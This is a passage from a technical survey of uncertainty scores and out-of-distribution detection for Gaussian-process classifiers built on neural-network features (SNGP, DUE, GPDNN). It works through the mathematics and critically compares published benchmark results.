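In binary classification, the GP's value f(x) is a logit, and the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)) turns it into the probability of the first class. The posterior for f(x) is roughly Gaussian, with mean m(x) and variance v(x), so p is uncertain too. Averaging p over this Gaussian gives the predicted probability p̄. Four scores follow:

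- The posterior variance v(x), often called the latent variance, is the uncertainty about the logit. It responds to unfamiliarity.
- Predictive entropy is the entropy of p̄. It responds to both ambiguity and unfamiliarity.
- Mutual information between the label and the function is the entropy of p̄ minus the average entropy of p. It is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the true value of f(x). It responds mainly to unfamiliarity, but ambiguity affects it as well.
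- The maximum probability after a mean-field adjustment is the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄, with p̄ computed by a formula given below. It responds to both, and with two classes it ranks inputs in the same order as entropy if both use the same p̄.

The table compares them on four invented inputs. Entropy and mutual information are in bits, so the maximum is 1.

| Input | Mean logit | Variance | Adjusted maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
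|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 3 | 0.09 | 0.950 | 0.28 | 0.003 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0 | 0.09 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| Unfamiliar, mean near zero | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.135 |
| Unfamiliar, mean still high | 3 | 1 | 0.927 | 0.36 | 0.041 |

Entropy and maximum probability cannot distinguish the ambiguous input from the unfamiliar one with the same mean. They also make the last input look more certain than the ambiguous one, although the last input is much less familiar. Variance and mutual information are higher for both unfamiliar inputs than for either familiar one.

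Mutual information does not always do so. When the variance v is small, mutual information is approximately ½ v p(1 − p) nats, where p is the probability at the mean logit. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at the decision boundary. An ambiguous input with a variance of 0.3 has a mutual information of 0.049 bits, more than the last input in the table, whose variance is 1.

What mutual information measures also depends on how the model turns function values into labels. GPDNN's robustmax gives the winning class a fixed probability, say 0.999, so the entropy that remains once the function is known is the same for every input, about 0.015 bits with ten classes. Predictive entropy and mutual information therefore differ only by this constant and rank inputs identically. Neither isolates unfamiliarity, because both can be high even when the variance is tiny. If two classes tie for the highest mean,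 either could have the higher function value, and the mutual information is close to 1 bit.

### How far the variance lowers confidence

The average of a sigmoid over a Gaussian has no closed form. The usual approximation, which Liu and colleagues call the mean-field approximation, shrinks the logit:

p̄ ≈ sigmoid( m(x) / √(1 + (π/8) v(x)) )

A logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.953 with no variance, 0.950 with a variance of 0.09 and 0.927 with a variance of 1. Numerical integration gives 0.931 in the last case, so the effect is not small merely because the formula is approximate. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would take a variance of about 137, but the variance of a GP with an amplitude of 1 never exceeds 1.

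In an exact GP, confidence far from the data falls mainly because the mean returns to its prior value of zero. Suppose the amplitude is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the mean logit is 3 at the only training point. The next table separates the two effects as an input moves away from that point.

| Distance in length scales | Mean logit | Variance | Probability with the mean held at 3 | Probability from the mean alone | Probability from both |
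|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.67 | 0.935 | 0.861 | 0.835 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.927 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.927 | 0.508 | 0.507 |

A good detection result based on entropy or maximum probability may therefore owe little to the variance.

A larger amplitude gives the variance more influence. Liu and colleagues chose 20 for CIFAR-10, 7.5 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for ImageNet. Their paper uses "kernel amplitude" for both a and a², so a value of 20 could mean a prior variance of 20 or 400. If the weights have a prior precision of 1, a logit of 3 at a distant input would give a probability of 0.73 in the first case and 0.56 in the second.

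The amplitude is only loosely comparable to the constant in temperature scaling, because it affects unfamiliar inputs much more than familiar ones. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and +1, raising a² from 1 to 20 with the noise fixed raises the variance from 1 to 20 far from the training points, but only from 0.09 to 0.10 at a training point.

Liu and colleagues also found that the amplitude had little effect on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They suggest this is probably because multiplying the uncertainty by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. That is true when the score is the variance, but they used the maximum probability, and scaling the variance can change that ranking. For example, an input with logit 3 and variance 1 has an adjusted logit of 2.54, which ranks it above an input with logit 2 and no variance. If all variances are multiplied by 20, the first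 input's adjusted logit drops to 1.01, below the second's, which is still 2.

Tuning the amplitude on held-out data from the training distribution calibrates confidence on familiar inputs, but doesn't directly test whether confidence falls enough on unfamiliar ones.

### When the mean does not return to zero

Liu and colleagues prove that SNGP's prediction becomes uniform, or nearly so, as an input moves away from the training data. The proof assumes that the kernel between the input and every training point falls to zero. This holds for the RBF kernel, but SNGP approximates that kernel with a finite number of cosines, which keep oscillating at any distance instead of falling to zero.

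The size of the remaining oscillation is easy to estimate. SNGP's mean logit is φ(x)ᵀβ, where φ(x) contains D random cosine features and β is the vector of trained weights. Far from the data, the angles inside the cosines are effectively spread evenly around the circle, so the typical (root-mean-square) size of the mean logit is

a‖β‖ / √D

The feature vector has a length of about a, so a logit of 3 near the data requires a‖β‖ to be at least about 3. If a‖β‖ is 3 and D = 1,024, the typical logit far from the data is 0.09, which gives a probability of 0.52. But a complicated decision boundary may need larger weights. If a‖β‖ is 30, the typical logit far from the data is 0.94, and the probability is 0.72 before any adjustment for variance. SNGP's predictions therefore return only approximately to uniform far from the data, and anyone who has trained a model can compute this typical logit from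 its weights. Adjusting for variance may not correct the problem, since the variance can shrink everywhere as the training set grows.

Inducing-point models don't have this problem, because their kernel values do fall to zero. But DUE adds a learned constant to each class's function, so its logits far from the data return to those constants instead of zero. With two classes, a prior variance of 1 for each and constants that differ by 1, the class with the larger constant would have a probability of about 0.68 far from the data. The constants are probably similar when the classes are balanced, but on unbalanced data they may favour the common classes.

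### The case for a uniform prediction

Liu and colleagues use a game against nature to motivate distance awareness, and the same game explains why uniform predictions are the target. They judge predictions by strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Calibration error is not strictly proper, because a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling inputs apart.

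The result covers the Bregman scores, a family that includes the log loss and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, summed over classes). The data distribution outside the training domain can vary independently of the distribution inside it, so the worst-case loss splits into two separate parts. The model has no information about the label outside the domain, and a maximum-entropy theorem shows that the uniform prediction minimizes the worst-case loss there.

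With ten classes, a uniform prediction has a log loss of 2.3 whichever class is correct. A prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a log loss of 0.09 if the favoured class is correct and 4.6 if it is not. An opponent who sees this prediction before choosing the correct class will choose one of the others, so the loss will be 4.6.

The weak point is the assumption of an opponent, because most unfamiliar inputs are not chosen to cause the greatest harm. Liu and colleagues illustrate this opponent with a cancer model whose errors always point to a type needing a completely different treatment. If there were ten classes and the favoured class were correct for 40 percent of unfamiliar inputs, giving it a probability of 0.4 and dividing the rest equally would produce an average log loss of 1.99, lower than the uniform prediction's 2.3.

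The minimax argument also requires the input to have a correct label. No digit is correct for a picture of a shirt, so a digit classifier's loss on that picture is undefined. Even where the argument holds, it determines which probabilities to output, not which inputs to flag. The best prediction is uniform both for an unfamiliar input and for a familiar one whose classes are all equally likely. The argument is therefore a reason to lower confidence far from the data, but not to use entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs.

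### What more classes add

A classifier with K classes has K logits, each with its own variance, but the softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the logits' common level. A full Laplace approximation therefore keeps the prior variance of that common level, however much data there is.

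For example, suppose there are two classes, the prior variance is 1, and the data add 9 to each logit's precision at some input. With the links between the classes included, each logit has a variance of 0.53, which looks high, but their difference has a variance of only 0.11. SNGP drops the links and gets 0.10 for each logit and 0.20 for the difference. The 0.20 is almost twice the correct value, but it is still more useful as a score than 0.53. For a model that keeps the links, the variance of the difference between the two leading logits is a better score than the variance of either one.

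If all classes share one covariance, the mean-field formula divides all logits by the same number, so the predicted class never changes. The prediction can change when each class has its own covariance. For example, if one logit is 3 with a variance of 4 and another is 2.5 with no variance, the first shrinks to 1.87 while the second stays at 2.5, so the prediction switches to the second class.

DUE uses sampling instead of a formula. Liu and colleagues found that the two approaches performed similarly. With DUE's 32 draws, sampling noise would give p̄ a standard error of about 0.04 for the unfamiliar input in the first table with mean 0 and variance 1.

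Some closed-form approximations can lose the effect of the variance. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) derives one for the softmax in which each class's probability is proportional to exp(m + v/2), where m and v are the mean and variance of that class's logit. If all classes have the same variance, the factor exp(v/2) cancels and the variance doesn't affect the probabilities.

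They propose replacing the softmax with a function applied to each logit separately, followed by division by the sum. With the sigmoid, the probability of class k is approximately

sigmoid(mₖ / √(1 + (π/8) vₖ)) / Σⱼ sigmoid(mⱼ / √(1 + (π/8) vⱼ))

If the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal replaces the sigmoid, the average for each class is exact, and the only error comes from averaging the numerator and denominator separately. Matching the first two moments to a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of class probabilities) gives entropy and mutual information without sampling. In the reported tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which included SNGP, this approach gave better uncertainty estimates than sampling with a softmax. The gain comes from changing the output function as well as from the formula, so the tests don't show that an existing softmax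 model would improve.

Another option is the Dempster–Shafer score, K / (K + Σₖ exp(mₖ)), which Liu and colleagues test. It depends on the size of the logits. With ten classes, it is 0.5 if all logits are zero, 0.0005 if one is 10 and the rest are zero, and 0.0002 if two are 10. It can therefore separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones without using the variance, provided that the mean logits return to zero for unfamiliar inputs. It improved SNGP's detection of SVHN images but slightly worsened a CIFAR-100 model's detection of CIFAR-10 images.

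### Matching the score to the task

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no single score is best for every task. They start from a loss function and define total uncertainty as the expected loss under the model's own predictive distribution. The aleatoric part is the expected loss that would remain if the true class probabilities were known, and the epistemic part is the difference. With the log loss, total uncertainty is the predictive entropy, the aleatoric part is the average entropy and the epistemic part is the mutual information. With the zero-one loss, which counts errors, total uncertainty is 1 minus the largest averaged probability.

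In selective prediction, accepting inputs in order of expected loss, lowest first, provably minimizes the expected loss averaged over all coverage levels. The right score is therefore the total uncertainty for the loss used to judge the system. An experiment with a random forest on a dataset of forest types supported this, and matching the score to the loss mattered most for the zero-one loss. But the proof applies to the true expected loss, and the score is only the model's estimate of it. The model can give an unfamiliar input with a high mean logit a low estimated loss and still misclassify it.

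The OOD detection experiments used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 to compare the epistemic scores from three losses. Mutual information had the highest AUROC for all three methods (dropout, ensembles and a Laplace approximation) on all three OOD datasets, but it led the Brier version by only 0.004 to 0.013. The comparison covered only these epistemic scores, so it doesn't show that mutual information beats predictive entropy or a GP's posterior variance.

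There is also evidence against using epistemic scores, such as mutual information, to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested it on a mixture of 80 percent CIFAR-10 and 20 percent SVHN images. The SVHN images mostly had high predictive entropy, but their mutual information was not systematically higher than that of the CIFAR-10 images. On average, mutual information rose with the aleatoric part of the entropy. They also cite benchmarks in which aleatoric scores detected OOD inputs better than epistemic ones.

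Mutual information has two problems as a score for unfamiliarity. The approximation ½ v p(1 − p) suggests the first, which is that mutual information depends on ambiguity through the factor p(1 − p). Aldomà and colleagues point out the second, which is that the mutual information of an ensemble of M networks cannot exceed log M, or 2.3 bits for five networks. A Gaussian posterior has no such limit, but an estimate from 32 samples cannot exceed 5 bits, even though the maximum for 1,000 classes is almost 10. The posterior variance avoids both problems, but it still depends on whether the feature extractor keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from the training data.

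Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a convention that depends on the model and its features. For example, if a feature extractor discards colour, objects that differ only in colour are ambiguous to the GP, although a better network could tell them apart.

A system that must both flag unfamiliar inputs and withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong needs two scores. The posterior variance is the most direct score for flagging unfamiliar inputs, and mutual information is a reasonable alternative. Because the evidence conflicts, both should be compared with the plain maximum probability on the same model. Total predictive uncertainty is the better score for withholding likely errors. In classification, this means the maximum averaged probability if the goal is a low error rate, or predictive entropy if the goal is a low log loss. In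 regression judged by squared error, it means the total variance, v(x) + s².

The score should also measure uncertainty in the quantity the decision depends on. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' medical experiment, DUE predicts a person's outcome with and without treatment, and the decision depends on the difference. They therefore use the variance of that difference to choose which cases to refer to an expert. They compute it from joint samples of the two outcomes, because the separate variances omit the correlation between them.

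## Testing the signal on unfamiliar inputs

To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, researchers train a model on one dataset, then compute an uncertainty score for held-out inputs from that dataset and for inputs from a different one. The AUROC summarizes how well the score separates the two groups. Models that put a Gaussian process (GP) on a network's features have done well in several such tests since 2017. But a November 2026 comparison of 23 methods found that one of these models, SNGP, was worse than an ordinary network at detecting OOD images.

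### What a fair test needs

Far out-of-distribution (OOD) data look clearly different from the training data, while near OOD data look similar but belong to other classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the house numbers in SVHN are far OOD, and CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of other objects, is near OOD. A test should include both, because a detector can detect far OOD data from simple cues such as colour or blur.

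Hofman and colleagues' 2026 comparison, run with their software package *probly*, uses iNaturalist (photographs of wild species) and Textures as far sets for ImageNet. Its near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images of classes that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's. NINCO's creators inspected all 5,879 of its images by hand because earlier OOD sets for ImageNet had included objects from ImageNet's own classes. Such contamination limits the score any method can reach. If 5 percent of the OOD images show training classes, and a detector treats them like ordinary images, its AUROC can't exceed 0.975 even if it is perfect on the rest.

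Both groups of images should also go through the same preprocessing. Otherwise the detector may respond to resizing or compression instead of content.

The OOD test data should not be used to choose the layer, length scale, score or threshold. Someone who tries ten scores on SVHN and reports the best one has fitted the detector to SVHN. If tuning on OOD data is unavoidable, the final test should use OOD data of a different kind.

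Comparing methods requires several training runs with different random seeds because the differences between methods are often small. In SNGP's evaluation, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN varied by about 0.02 between seeds. If 0.02 is the standard deviation for each of two methods whose true averages differ by 0.01, comparing one run of each will rank the worse method higher more than a third of the time.

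AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so test results should also include the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate, such as the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the detector catches 95 percent of OOD inputs. Many papers instead report the share of OOD inputs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of ordinary ones. The two rates can differ greatly, so a report has to state which one it gives.

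Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 95 percent of them while flagging 10 percent of the ordinary inputs. It raises 95 correct alarms and 990 false ones. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs.

The baseline should be an ordinary network with the same architecture and training, scored by its maximum probability or predictive entropy, because a weak baseline can make any new method look good. Ordinary networks separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN reached an AUROC of 0.85 in Hein and colleagues' 2018 study, 0.932 in the DUE tests and 0.946 in the SNGP tests. The range of these scores is several times larger than either GP model's improvement over its own baseline.

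### GPDNN's transfer tests

The earliest of these tests measured the quality of predictions on unfamiliar inputs rather than measuring detection directly. In 2017, Bradshaw and colleagues trained GPDNN on MNIST and tested it on three other sets of digits: ANOMNIST, Semeion and SVHN. They converted the images to greyscale and shrank them to MNIST's size. All the images show digits, so a prediction can still be correct, and the log likelihood (the average log probability of the correct digit) can be computed. A classifier that always gives the ten digits equal probability has a log likelihood of −2.3.

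They used a small convolutional network and a deeper one, each with and without a GP. The table gives accuracy, then log likelihood.

| Test set | Small network | Small network with GP | Deeper network | Deeper network with GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0%, −0.04 | 99.3%, −0.04 | 99.6%, −0.02 | 99.4%, −0.04 |
| ANOMNIST | 78.1%, −1.13 | 83.1%, −0.82 | 88.9%, −0.46 | 86.7%, −0.86 |
| Semeion | 24.9%, −9.61 | 32.0%, −2.84 | 45.0%, −4.84 | 31.7%, −3.46 |
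| SVHN | 30.4%, −4.69 | 27.6%, −2.15 | 37.1%, −2.84 | 23.2%, −2.60 |

On the two harder sets, both GP models had a better log likelihood than either plain network. The largest difference was on Semeion, whose digits sometimes reach the edge of the image, while MNIST's have a margin. The plain small network and its GP version were both usually wrong on Semeion, but the plain network was very confident and the GP version much less so.

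Part of that difference may come from the likelihood rather than the GP. GPDNN uses robustmax, which here splits a probability of 0.001 evenly among the nine losing digits. Every digit therefore gets a probability of at least 0.00011, and the log likelihood of a single image cannot fall below −9.1. The plain softmax network has no such limit, and its average log likelihood on Semeion is below −9.1.

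By a rough calculation, a classifier that matched the plain small network's 24.9 percent accuracy on the Semeion images, but was fully confident on all of them, would score about −6.8 with robustmax. The floor could therefore account for about 2.8 of the 6.8 points that separate the two small networks, and the rest would have to come from lower confidence or higher accuracy. The same calculation for SVHN gives −6.3, which is worse than the plain network's actual score, so the floor is a less likely explanation there.

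The results also depend on the network. Adding the GP to the deeper network lowered accuracy on all four test sets and nearly doubled the loss on ANOMNIST, the easiest of the three new sets. All four models had a worse log likelihood on Semeion than a classifier that gives each digit a probability of 0.1 for every image. The experiment is evidence that a GP can reduce overconfidence on shifted digits, but it does not show that any score computed from the GP can separate these digits from MNIST's.

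### CIFAR-10 against house numbers

By 2021 the usual test was to train on CIFAR-10 and detect SVHN images as unfamiliar. To evaluate DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a Wide ResNet for every method and ran each one five times. They used predictive entropy as the score for every model except DUQ.

| Method | Relative runtime | Accuracy | AUROC (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wide ResNet | 1 | 96.2% | 0.932 (0.008) |
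| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 0.940 (0.003) |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 0.940 (0.006) |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 0.958 (0.005) |
| SV-DKL with DUE's network | 2 | 95.7% | 0.959 (0.001) |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 (0.005) |

DUE's lead of 0.026 over the ordinary network is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ensemble's lead over DUE is 0.009, with a standard error of about 0.007, so it could be due to chance. DUE detected unfamiliar inputs almost as well as the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation, although its accuracy was one percentage point lower.

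The ranking of DUE and SNGP is less certain. SNGP's developers used the same type of network and the same pair of datasets but scored images by the maximum probability after adjusting for variance. They obtained an AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP, slightly above DUE's 0.958, and 0.946 for the ordinary network. Switching to the Dempster–Shafer score raised SNGP's AUROC to 0.984, a larger gain than replacing the ordinary network with SNGP had produced. A fair comparison should therefore offer every method the same choice of scores.

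DUE's evaluation also uses only one far out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset, images of house numbers, and reports no false-positive rate. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in obvious ways, so the result is little evidence of whether DUE would detect an eleventh animal species when the classifier was trained on ten.

### Near and far data in SNGP's evaluation

The SNGP paper also tests near data and averages each result over ten seeds. Its ablation compares SNGP with other single networks. The next table adds two methods that average several predictions. Dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages ten passes, while the ensemble averages ten ordinary networks. All values are AUROCs.

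| Training data and OOD data | Ordinary network | SNGP | Dropout | Ensemble | Ensemble of SNGP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN (far) | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.934 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN (far) | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.819 |

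A single SNGP model beat the ensemble of ordinary networks on both far-OOD tests but lost to it on both near-OOD tests. One would expect this if near-OOD images often land among the training features, where a GP cannot distinguish them from training images. The members of an ensemble have different feature extractors, so some may separate images that others map close together. Combining the two methods gave the best result in three of the four tests, but it requires the full computation of an ensemble.

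IsoMax+, another method in the same evaluation, also uses distance but has no posterior variance. It trains the network to place each image near a learned prototype for its class and far from the other prototypes. When trained on CIFAR-10, it matched SNGP at detecting SVHN images (0.959) and beat it at detecting CIFAR-100 images (0.918). It did worse than the ordinary network in both tests when trained on CIFAR-100, so the advantage did not carry over to a task with more classes.

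On the CLINC assistant requests, SNGP had an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.897 for the ordinary BERT model. This improvement of 0.072 was larger than any of its four on images.

### Good detection but poor ranking of errors

A detector can recognize inputs from an unfamiliar dataset but still be poor at predicting when a model will make mistakes. In 2022, Postels and colleagues tested this on data that shift gradually away from the training distribution. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the test images at five severity levels. The classes stay the same, so each prediction can still be scored as right or wrong.

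The test also covers semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. One dataset contains corrupted photographs of street scenes, and the other comes from a driving simulator in which the sun sinks from overhead to below the horizon and rain increases in four steps.

The AUROC in this table is the probability that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one, not a measure of OOD detection.

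| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street scenes, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

Postels and colleagues report that methods of this kind, which get their uncertainty from one deterministic network, were competitive at OOD detection but generally worse than dropout and ensembles at ranking errors. They found that only SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy. Their figures support this on three of the four datasets, but on simulated driving, SNGP was level with the ordinary network or very slightly behind.

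The density-based DDU performed worst. On simulated driving, its uncertainty was slightly higher for correct pixels than for wrong ones. Postels and colleagues attribute this to features containing information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. A road at dusk, for example, may look unlike any road in the training data and still be easy to label. SNGP is less affected because its score comes from the predicted probabilities, which fall both when classes are hard to tell apart and when an input is unfamiliar.

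They did not test DUE. They describe this property as calibration, although it concerns only the order of the scores. SNGP's developers measured calibration in the usual sense, as the gap between confidence and accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap was 0.153 for the ordinary network, 0.099 for SNGP and 0.092 for an ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the gaps were 0.258, 0.060 and 0.146, in the same order.

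These are large improvements for a single network, but the comparison favoured SNGP in one respect, because its kernel amplitude was tuned on held-out data and no results were reported for a temperature-scaled version of the ordinary network.

### The *probly* benchmark

The *probly* benchmark is the most recent broad test of SNGP, and its results contradict the earlier ones. Hofman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with three seeds per method. They scored each input by the method's epistemic uncertainty, where available, and averaged the AUROC separately over near and far datasets.

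| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Ordinary network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | – | – | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
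| Same ensemble, credal score | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

SNGP's AUROC was 0.012 to 0.028 lower than the ordinary network's in all four columns. Even temperature scaling detected OOD images better than SNGP did. Temperature scaling can change the AUROC because, with more than two classes, rescaling the logits may change how the images rank by entropy.

The last two rows use the same ten trained networks but different scores. The credal score takes the lowest and highest probability the networks give each class, and measures the gap between the smallest and largest entropy these ranges allow. Changing only the score improved the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.024.

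SNGP's poor result may have a similar cause. The benchmark computes SNGP's uncertainty from 100 samples of the GP, while SNGP's developers used the maximum probability after the variance adjustment. If sampling isolates the epistemic part of the uncertainty, it discards the information in the mean logits. These logits fall towards zero on unfamiliar inputs and probably explain much of SNGP's success in the earlier tests.

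The length scale is another possible cause. The standard deviation of SNGP's random weights is the inverse of the kernel's length scale. The benchmark sets this standard deviation to 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, giving length scales of 1 and 20. If a length scale is too short for the features, the variance saturates for ordinary test images as well as OOD ones, and the two groups become hard to separate.

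Some other results also suggest that some methods did not run as their developers intended. On CIFAR-10, the density-based model NatPN had an AUROC of 0.256 on near data and 0.220 on far data, so it usually scored OOD images as more familiar than the test images. Reversing the score would have given 0.744 and 0.780. One benchmark with fixed settings is therefore not enough to conclude that SNGP harms detection. But a user who adopts SNGP must also choose settings, and its advantage evidently does not hold under all reasonable ones.

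DDU did better than SNGP on three of the four averages but had the lowest value in the table for near-OOD data on ImageNet. A July 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg rates DDU, DUQ and DUE as top-tier OOD detectors that need little computation. The *probly* results support that rating for DDU only on CIFAR-10 and contradict it for DUQ, which was slightly worse than the ordinary network. The benchmark did not include DUE, so DUE's strong result on CIFAR-10 still lacks a comparable test on ImageNet.

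### A separate GP as a detector

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a GP only to detect OOD inputs. Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, build such a detector without using any OOD data:

1. Train a classifier as usual and take 32 features from one of its intermediate layers.
2. For each class, fit a GP to most of that class's training examples. The GP learns to predict the classifier's unnormalized score for the class from the 32 features.
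3. For a new input, take the class that the classifier predicts and compute that GP's mean and variance.
4. Measure how much this Gaussian differs from the GP's predictions at held-out examples of the class. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over those examples.
5. Flag the input if the average exceeds a threshold that about 95 percent of the held-out examples stay below.

The score depends on both the variance and the mean, which is high for ordinary examples of the class and near zero far from them.

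With MNIST as the training data, the detector caught 76 percent of the clothing images in FashionMNIST and nearly all images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. The best competing method on FashionMNIST, the energy score (a summary of the size of the logits), caught 61 percent. With a classifier trained on ten ImageNet classes, the GP detector caught only 18 to 51 percent of the images across six OOD sets. ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input, caught more on all six sets. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the training features, caught more on five, but it used labelled OOD data to set its threshold.

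The AUROCs that the paper reports for the GP detector are not comparable with those for the other methods. Each one equals the average of two rates at a single threshold, the share of ordinary inputs accepted and the share of OOD inputs caught. For FashionMNIST, these rates are 0.9546 and 0.7556, which average to the reported 0.8551. The reported value also changes with the threshold, which a true AUROC cannot do. The shares of OOD images caught at a 95 percent acceptance rate are better evidence.

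Some of the results for competing methods also look wrong. In the ImageNet tests, the energy score has AUROCs between 0.02 and 0.09. An uninformative score would get 0.5, so values this low usually mean that someone reversed the score's sign. With the sign corrected, the energy score would reach 0.91 to 0.98 and would probably beat the GP detector easily. The claim that the GP outperforms the other methods therefore lacks reliable support.

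### Replacing the Gaussian posterior

Lin, Patane and colleagues propose changing the approximate posterior in *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (AAAI 2026). They trained a ResNet-18 with a sparse variational GP on CIFAR-100 and found that its scores for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images overlapped substantially. They attribute the overlap to the Gaussian form of the variational distribution and replace the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a series of invertible functions that can turn a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution.

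The overlap is weak evidence against the Gaussian form, because this pair of datasets is hard for every method. In SNGP's evaluation, all the models trained on CIFAR-100 had AUROCs between 0.786 and 0.819 for detecting CIFAR-10 inputs, including the ordinary network and the ensemble, which don't use a GP.

Besides changing the distribution, the new method uses its GP to describe uncertainty about the network's weights rather than about a function of the features. To compute its OOD score, it multiplies a layer's features by the gradient of the loss with respect to them, using the network's own prediction as the label, and measures how much of the result lies outside the space spanned by a learned matrix. The score does not use a posterior variance.

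Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.999 for an ImageNet model against both SVHN and CIFAR-10. BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, reached 0.943 on SVHN and 0.899 on CIFAR-10. Both are far OOD sets of 32-by-32-pixel images, which may be recognizable from their blur once enlarged to the size of ImageNet photographs. Because the score and the distribution changed together, the result does not isolate the flow's contribution.

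The paper also includes a theorem implying that familiar and unfamiliar inputs separate completely if a certain margin is large enough. The theorem cannot be correct as stated, because the margin depends on the trained network and not on which inputs count as unfamiliar. If the two groups were swapped, the condition would still hold, but the theorem would then imply the opposite ordering. The paper acknowledges that the condition cannot be proved in practice because the unfamiliar inputs are unknown during training.

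### What a GP adds to distances and densities

Density and distance scores are natural alternatives to a GP's variance because they use the same features and are easier to fit. A Gaussian density score fits a mean and covariance to the features of each class. Mahalanobis distance uses the same quantities but measures only how far an input lies from a mean. A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the closest training features, and kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) measures the error in reconstructing a new input from the main directions of variation in the training data. All four scores are closely related to the GP's variance.

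The connection with Mahalanobis distance is clearest for a linear kernel, a² g(x)ᵀg(x′). If G is the matrix whose rows are the n training feature vectors, the GP's posterior variance is

v(x) = s² g(x)ᵀ (GᵀG + (s²/a²) I)⁻¹ g(x)

If the features have mean zero, GᵀG/n is their covariance matrix. With plenty of data, v(x) is therefore almost exactly s²/n times the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, and the two scores rank inputs in the same order. SNGP's variance is also a regularized Mahalanobis distance, measured from the origin in the space of the 1,024 random cosines, with less weight on training images that the model classifies confidently.

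For an RBF kernel, the closest relative is kernel PCA. Write λᵢ for the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K and tᵢ(x) for the coordinate of a new input along the corresponding kernel component, without subtracting the mean. The posterior variance is

v(x) = a² − Σᵢ tᵢ(x)² λᵢ / (λᵢ + s²)

Kernel PCA keeps only the components with the largest eigenvalues, so its reconstruction error is a² minus the sum of tᵢ(x)² over those components. The GP variance subtracts these terms for all components, but gives less weight to those with smaller eigenvalues. The noise variance sets how quickly the weights fall, which replaces the choice of how many components to keep. With a noise variance of 0.1, a component with eigenvalue 10 gets a weight of 99 percent, one with eigenvalue 0.1 gets 50 percent, and one with eigenvalue 0.001 gets 1 percent.

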